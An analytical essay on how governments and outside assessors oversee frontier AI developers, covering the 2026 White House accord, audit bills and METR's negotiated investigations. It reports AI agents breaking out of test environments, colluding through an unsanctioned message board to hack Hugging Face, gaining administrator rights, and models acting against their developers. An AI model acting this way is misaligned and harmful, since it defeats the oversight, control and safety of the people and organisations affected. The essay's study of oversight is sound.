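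Going to court would be difficult too. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the usual procedures for American courts to review agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it is likely to lose many weeks of sales before a judge decides.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million. This isn't evidence that donations affected how the government treated any model, but a published standard would let people check.

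The events of the summer show that the US government can stop or slow a release. Whether the order also made the models safer depends on what changed between 12 and 30 June. If Anthropic repaired a serious weakness in that time, the order achieved what a good inspectorate would want, but it didn't reduce the risk if Anthropic restored the same models with the same safeguards.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

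By September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an agreement at the White House.

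The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
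4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everybody above and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This design is sensible in principle and resembles how banks organise their own checks. The people who run the controls are separate from those who check them, and both have access to the board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a promise to "empower" the internal team, which forms the second layer, but the accord does not specify what powers the team should have or whether it can delay a release.

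The reports go to the company's own board, and the accord gives officials no right to read them. It also does not specify which models an audit must cover or who may serve as auditor. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could ask its auditor to examine only the controls on its public chatbot and still meet its commitments.

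The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published a set it had agreed with the six companies. The first two columns below follow the list in Stan's report of the announcement. The third column gives the least a company could do without breaking its promise.

| Deadline | Commitment | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team that cannot delay a release |
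| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract, with the work to start later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A plan with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Low standards that the company wrote itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | An attempt to arrange the meeting |

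The first commitment in the December list is only to have a team "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the first layer monitors models, and the internal team in the second layer checks that the monitoring works. A company could meet the December commitment by renaming its existing safety team, and nobody inside the company would then be checking that team's work.

The dates are still useful because journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad next to five competitors that have one. But auditors have no deadline for finishing. A developer could hire a firm in December, spend the spring negotiating what the firm may see, and release two more models before the first report arrives.

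The accord also has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

No one has the legal job of enforcing the accord, either. The closest thing to an enforcer is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead its working group on the accord, and another member is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

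In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force had not decided what it would do to companies that ignored this warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week.

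The task force may still decide how the government should handle AI. It has 120 days from the meeting on 15 October to do so, which gives it until mid-February 2027. A company that missed the January deadlines would do so about two weeks before the task force is due to finish, which is a good reason to meet them.

Existing law might also cover some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has long treated false public statements about privacy and security as deceptive business practices. It could perhaps treat a developer's announcement of an independent audit the same way if the developer never commissioned one. The agency would have a much harder case against a developer whose audit was late, or one that hired an auditor and showed it very little.

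Some large developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not among the accord's six signatories, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

### Contracts, bad publicity and the threat of a law

A government that can't compel a developer to accept inspection can still refuse to buy from it. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks. A customer like that could require testing before each new version, or quick notice of incidents, and cancel the contract if the supplier refused. These requirements would need no new law, and the supplier would have agreed to them.

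Government contracts are small compared with what the largest developers now raise elsewhere. The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million each. By September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Losing a government contract would damage a developer's reputation more than its finances. A contract would also normally cover only the product the government buys, not unreleased models the developer uses internally.

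A defence ministry buying a model wants the most capable one it can get, and may dislike safeguards that make the model refuse its requests. The pressure on Anthropic to remove protections was the opposite of what a safety inspector would want. So procurement helps an inspectorate only when the officials who sign the contracts care about the same risks as the officials who test the models.

The British government's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, covers both the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memorandum is not legally binding, but a developer that wants more public-sector work has a reason to cooperate with the institute. Britain otherwise has less to bargain with than the US, because most of the leading developers are American.

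A government can use publicity as leverage without having a contract with the developer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord came less than two weeks later, when voters were also objecting to new data centres before the midterm elections. That timing suggests that public anger helped push the companies to negotiate. But the government had already got two models withdrawn that summer, so public anger alone may not have been enough.

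Bad publicity works best on facts that outsiders can check. They can all find out whether a company has named an auditor, but hardly any of them can find out whether the auditor saw the model that the company's own engineers use. A developer under public pressure will therefore tend to do what the public can see first. An institute that knows more may have promised to keep that information confidential.

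The remaining substitute for a legal right to inspect is the prospect of a law. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A developer that expects legislation has reason to act early, both to influence what the law will require by showing what it already does and in the hope that legislators will decide they no longer need one.

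The second reason makes this kind of pressure unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled. If enough legislators agree with Sacks, the accord will weaken the threat that helped produce it, and the companies will have less reason to keep their promises.

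The threat of legislation has grown for now. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The new Congress meets in January, so a company that misses its deadlines that month would give a bill's sponsors an example to cite. Developers may still risk missing them, because legislators in California and New York have already dropped outside audits from their bills once.

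## Following audit duties while the rules are written

Legislators often decide how much power an inspector will have long before any inspection. Successive drafts of a law show when limits on that power appeared, but rarely who asked for them.

### The clauses California and New York dropped

California came closest to an audit duty with SB 1047 in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's original bill had developers certify their own compliance. The amended version that passed that August would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one.

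Wiener accepted amendments in August that he said dealt with the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. The amendments removed a planned state agency for advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, but kept the audit clause. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. Anthropic influenced the bill and OpenAI publicly opposed it, but neither fact shows that a developer's objection to audits caused the veto.

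Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, whose July text postponed annual audits until 2030. Legislators deleted the audit clause in September, shortly before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly independent audit when it was introduced in March 2025, but the version that passed in June did not.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the month the audit clause was removed. The dates alone can't establish that the company traded its support for the deletion. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, which could also explain the change. A letter asking for the deletion, or a statement from Wiener about why he agreed to it, would be much better evidence.

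### An exception for developers who can't find an evaluator

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outside evaluation. The code of practice adds that, in a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, and their first draft, in November 2024, asked developers to arrange independent testing before release.

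The final code of July 2025 kept the duty to use outside evaluators but added detailed exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It is also excused if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, its own assessment must account for the extra uncertainty.

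The second exception deals with a real shortage of evaluators, but it gives developers some control over whether the duty applies. If a company offered a week of black-box access and kept the right to edit the report, good evaluators might well refuse, and the company could still say that it had looked for one. The drafters could have closed this gap by making developers publish the terms they offered, or by letting the AI Office suggest an evaluator when a search failed.

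Developers could influence the code through written comments, which were open to all participants, and through separate workshops with the drafters, to which the Commission invited them. Meta refused to sign the final version, and Google signed it but warned that some requirements might expose trade secrets. None of this public information shows who proposed the exceptions.

### From 90 mandatory days to 30 voluntary ones

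The American executive order of June 2026 also became weaker during drafting. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials cut a mandatory 90-day review of new models to a voluntary 30-day one and substituted collaboration for formal authority to evaluate models. It doesn't identify anyone who asked for the cut. Developers would benefit from it, but some officials opposed regulation on principle and may not have needed persuading.

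Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that on 4 August the White House presented its review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. Officials largely left out smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights.

Nolan's sources say the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either term. Officials also told developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A reviewer who first sees a finished model a month before launch has little chance to influence its training.

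Some of the reported terms would inconvenience developers. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. It therefore seems unlikely that the companies simply wrote the framework themselves. Officials had also finished it three days before the August meeting, so the companies' attendance shows only that they saw it before the public did, although they may have commented earlier. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain the framework and records of its legal basis. If it wins, the documents may help show how officials arrived at the terms.

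### What the FRONTIER Act would let auditors see

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more ambitious proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), Obernolte said they wanted comments so they could strengthen the draft before formally introducing it. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

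In July, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It splits the audit duty between an ordinary auditor and a licensed verifier. The auditor checks each year whether a developer followed its own published safety plan, which must meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. The verifier continuously assesses whether the plan and the company's safety work are good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. The table compares the July bill with the June draft, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* and the Washington Examiner.

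| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that a developer follows its plan | A licensed verifier | Any competent and financially independent auditor |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Who issues licences | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
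| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

A developer with $2 billion in revenue would have needed a licensed verifier under the June draft. Under the July bill, it would need only an ordinary auditor, provided it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. That auditor could report that the company had broken its plan but would have no duty to judge whether the plan was adequate.

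Both kinds of assessor could demand the records, systems and staff interviews reasonably necessary for their work. But the developer could stop an ordinary auditor from taking notes or copying anything, and make the auditor read everything at the company's offices. An auditor who had to read 3,000 pages of logs that way would struggle to write a precise report. Restrictions on a licensed verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

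At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. An ordinary auditor would send its report to the developer, which could redact it before publication. The Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy. But the people who could sue the developer, the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opt in, would apparently get only the redacted one. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report.

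A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also says that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of such a risk, which might make it harder to repeat an order like June's export ban.

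The duty to hire a verifier would start slowly. Suppose Congress passed the bill in March 2027. The Commerce Department would have until about the end of August to write the licensing rules. If it then took six months to license the first verifier able to take a client, the largest developers would have until early 2029 to hire one. The bill sets no deadline for that first license, so a slow department or a lack of applicants could postpone the duty indefinitely. The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties for catastrophic risks, and if that ban took effect at once, no state could add one while the federal duty was pending.

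Supporters of outside audits influenced the July text. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for the changes and praised the audit provisions. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, thanked the sponsors for incorporating improvements. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed its limits on state law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical.

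It is less clear why the revenue threshold for licensed verifiers rose tenfold. In June the industry had complained about the audits, and the change exempts medium-sized developers from the more demanding ones. But the sponsors may equally have worried that there would be too few verifiers.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

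### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill for mandatory review of advanced models. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Warner's office told Belmore (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*) that Republican Ted Cruz objected. The attempt therefore doesn't show how many senators support the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing it, but it too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

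Six companies signed the White House accord that same day. No public evidence shows that any of them asked Cruz to object, though the timing might suggest that voluntary promises helped defeat a compulsory review. Cruz was also working on a competing bill on catastrophic biological and nuclear threats with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Semafor reported that developers and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on its unpublished text. Outsiders can't compare the drafts, so they may never learn what the feedback changed.

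*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a mid-September draft from Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

A review can be mandatory without giving the reviewer power to block a release. An earlier Warner bill, the Secure AI Act, would have required developers to give the government access to their most capable models. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would not have needed approval to release those models or had to fix what testers found. The director of the National Security Agency would have sent them nonbinding guidance.

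### Objections that a better draft could meet

Developers and their trade associations usually raise the same few objections to compulsory audits, and drafters can answer most of them without deleting the duty.

Trade secrets and security are the most serious concerns. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone with ordinary black-box access can sometimes extract training data or copy a model's abilities, and an auditor with deeper access could leak more. A law can let developers keep sensitive material on their own premises and redact the public report, as the FRONTIER Act would. Each extra person with access still adds some risk of a leak, but companies already accept that risk with their own employees and contractors.

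Audit costs matter much more for a start-up than for OpenAI, but a spending threshold largely solves this problem. The smallest developer covered by the FRONTIER Act's annual audit would spend about $330 million a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add about 1.5% to its spending.

Because standards are not yet mature, claims about what the first audits can prove should be modest. Even without an agreed standard for what makes a model safe, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers with competing methods to make the harder judgement of whether a model is safe, and would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its methods stopped working.

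There are also too few qualified auditors, partly because no American law yet requires the largest developers to hire them. A law could name a start date several years away, which would give new firms a reason to train staff. It could also have a government institute audit any developer that still couldn't find an auditor by then. SB 53's audit clause would have taken effect in 2030, leaving more than four years for standards and auditors to develop, but legislators deleted it. That suggests they had a reason other than the lack of standards and auditors, perhaps a preference for federal rules or doubts about whether Newsom would sign the bill.

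In public, the heads of the leading developers now support outside testing. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares proposals that three of them published in 2026:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release from its first day, modelled on the US aviation regulator.
- Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory.
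- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum led by the US that certifies companies and countries, and that uses access to models and markets to make them comply.

Only Amodei's proposal would give a government agency stop authority from the start. Under Hassabis's proposal, a developer could at first decline a review, and the reviewing body would depend on the companies it reviews for funding. Critics quoted by Axios also worry about regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can afford a complicated certification process that would be too much for smaller rivals.

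All three want national rules instead of a different law in each state. A developer can therefore sincerely support independent testing and still oppose every state bill that would require it. While the federal bills are stuck, opposing the state bills leaves American developers with no legal duty to admit an outside auditor.

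## Agreeing the terms of an outside investigation

Where no law requires a developer to admit outside assessors, they have to negotiate access. The two sides agree beforehand what the assessor may examine, how long it may stay and what it may publish. A developer can therefore admit excellent investigators and answer them honestly while still excluding the subject it least wants to discuss.

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, carried out most of the investigations in this section. It usually publishes the main terms of an investigation alongside its findings, so readers can compare terms across investigations.

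### Nine terms that decide what an assessor can find

| Term | How it can limit the findings |
|---|---|
| Questions | An assessor that agrees to study how a model behaved may have no right to ask why the safeguards failed |
| Dates covered | Earlier and later events stay out, even if they had the same cause |
| Days on site | An assessor in a hurry has to rely on samples and summaries |
| Data | If the developer picks the records, the assessor sees only what the developer's search turned up |
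| Interviews | The developer may choose which employees talk |
| Payment | An assessor that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep it happy |
| Redaction | The developer can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion, which readers then can't check |
| Veto | The developer can stop the whole report, and the public may never learn that there was one |
| Right to disclose limits | Without it, readers can't tell a complete report from a heavily cut one |

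An assessor's right to disclose the limits it worked under partly makes up for weak terms elsewhere in the agreement. Suppose an assessor finds ten problems and the developer redacts eight. The published report would look the same as one on a company with only two problems, unless the assessor had the right to add that important evidence is missing. With that statement, readers still don't know what was redacted, but they know not to treat two as the total.

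### Six days at OpenAI

After its models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, worked under a contract with METR.

The parties reached an agreement on 29 July, and the researchers started that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more on 5 August and another two on 15 August. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

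The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI also use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
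7. Did the test the agents were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh. The request was reasonable, because many of the agents had received tasks without knowing that they were impossible to complete honestly. The question was also fairly comfortable for OpenAI, because a faulty test is easier to fix than a faulty model.

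The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what could be done about it. The seven agreed questions all concern a single incident, and the omitted topics would have helped readers judge the chance of another.

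The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. So the investigation cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The researchers disclose these limits, and they state that they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident or see the report before it came out.

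OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) mentions two things that fell outside them: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The cut-off date also weakened a finding about events before it. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The agents could have edited or deleted messages in between. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

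### What the extra visits added

On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. That was a sensible way to study the attack, but it could easily miss agents that had helped plan it without doing anything that looked like hacking.

The researchers noted this weakness in a draft. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. Some duplicated the first set, and the total came to about 1,300.

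To check whether the new set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the records captured a bit over 90% of that activity. An assessor can test a developer's selection this way only if it has two sets of records to compare. With the transcripts alone, the researchers would have had to take OpenAI's word that no important agents were missing.

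The extra time also allowed the team to correct a misunderstanding. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was a stage of a large project. It was in fact an agent's name, usually that of the agent organising much of the work. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the researchers would have published that mistake or left the matter out.

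Six days was still far too short to read all the transcripts. If all three researchers had read for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and a million tokens is roughly as long as eight novels.

The researchers therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The researchers did not catch it lying deliberately, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's product reading its transcripts.

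METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. This is less worrying than a fee because they spent it all on the investigation. However, it let OpenAI control how fast they could work. The company raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Another developer could provide the same records but keep the limit at 40 million, which could make the analysis take up to ten times as long.

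The outside researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. The company told them its own researchers could not use it either.

### Writing about a company that may not invite you back

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, but the researchers could say whether it had removed anything important. They report that it had not, except where noted in the text.

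One visible restriction was that OpenAI allowed the public report to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so. This is a fairly mild form of redaction, because readers can see where it happened and still learn roughly what the agent was thinking.

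OpenAI's comments went beyond confidential material, and the researchers edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They write that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims.

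Few assessors would volunteer this, and it makes the report easier to use. Readers can probably rely on its facts, but should be more careful about how serious the wording makes them sound, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher.

The assessors' concern about losing future access was partly for the public, which may learn nothing about the next such incident if the developer keeps outsiders away. But the same reasoning will apply to every later investigation, so the pressure to be gentle won't fade as assessors gain experience. A legal right of entry would remove most of that pressure, because a developer that disliked one report could not refuse the next visit.

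The researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made time for their questions during a busy period, and supplied further data on request. This praise comes from people who had just explained that they wanted to encourage such invitations, but OpenAI could easily have refused most of these things. The exercise sets a good precedent for sharing data but a poor one for scope, because the next developer can cite it when it wants to exclude questions about its safeguards and repairs.

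### A pilot that companies could leave quietly

METR had already tried examining several developers at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The report assesses the risk that AI agents used inside these companies will act against the companies, for example by running where the companies can't see or control them.

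METR tested the companies' internal models with access to the models' written reasoning. It also reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies keep their agents under control, then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report and could not rewrite its conclusions.

The companies could also leave the pilot without a public announcement. Such a silent exit can make the published report misleading even if every sentence in it is true and no company has redacted anything important. If six companies join and two drop out after reading unflattering private reports, for example, the public reads only about the four that stayed and may assume that they represent the industry.

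On the other hand, the option to leave probably made it easier for the companies to agree to take part, since nobody had run this exercise before and their lawyers would want a way out. In future, METR could keep most of that benefit by publishing the number of companies that started but not the names of those that left.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR has a longer record with Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its own models and asks METR to review them. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR published its assessments of the original report and a revised draft, and explained how the two assessments differed.

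In May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic drafted changes, and METR (2026) expected the company to include them in the public version. METR had no power to order these changes, but rewriting an argument takes a developer much less work than changing a model.

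Anthropic had more control over a review that METR published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

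METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic was willing to let this serious criticism be published, but that is weak evidence about how developers use vetoes in general, because the public only sees the reviews they decided not to block. Nobody can count how often developers use a veto unless assessors have the right to announce it.

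A veto can also affect a report without being used. Reviewers who know that a company can block the publication of months of work may soften their wording from the start, perhaps without noticing.

An unredacted review can still rest on evidence that readers can't see. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Examples in that version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had already cut those examples from the public version, so it had no need to redact the review.

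### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its largest investigation at Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems can help build better AI systems, progress might become too fast for safety work to keep up, and developers hold the best evidence about this.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers at OpenAI. At Anthropic, METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

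METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any findings depended on the missing material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

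Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company doubled the speed of its research would help its competitors, and faster competitors would make the safety problem worse. But the same reason could justify removing almost everything worth knowing about the subject. It also matches Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular cut for safety or commercial reasons.

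METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers can't examine the evidence and reach a different conclusion. If the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation, an honest summary would have told them most of what they needed.

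METR still disclosed information that the public could not have worked out from Anthropic's own publications. In August, Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

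METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public sentence was therefore accurate, but most readers would have imagined a wider gap, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

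Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's lightweight review in October, but it redacted a great deal from the assessment that followed eleven weeks of close access. Assessors with more access see more that has to be left out of their reports, so a report may have no redactions just because the assessor saw nothing sensitive.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Reuters reported on 13 October that the publication of independent reviews was in dispute. Two days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

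Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help people misuse the models and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Instead, outsiders can see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The company wants these outsiders to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer they are evaluating.

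Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, a place to work, and access to nearly the same tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). The report adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

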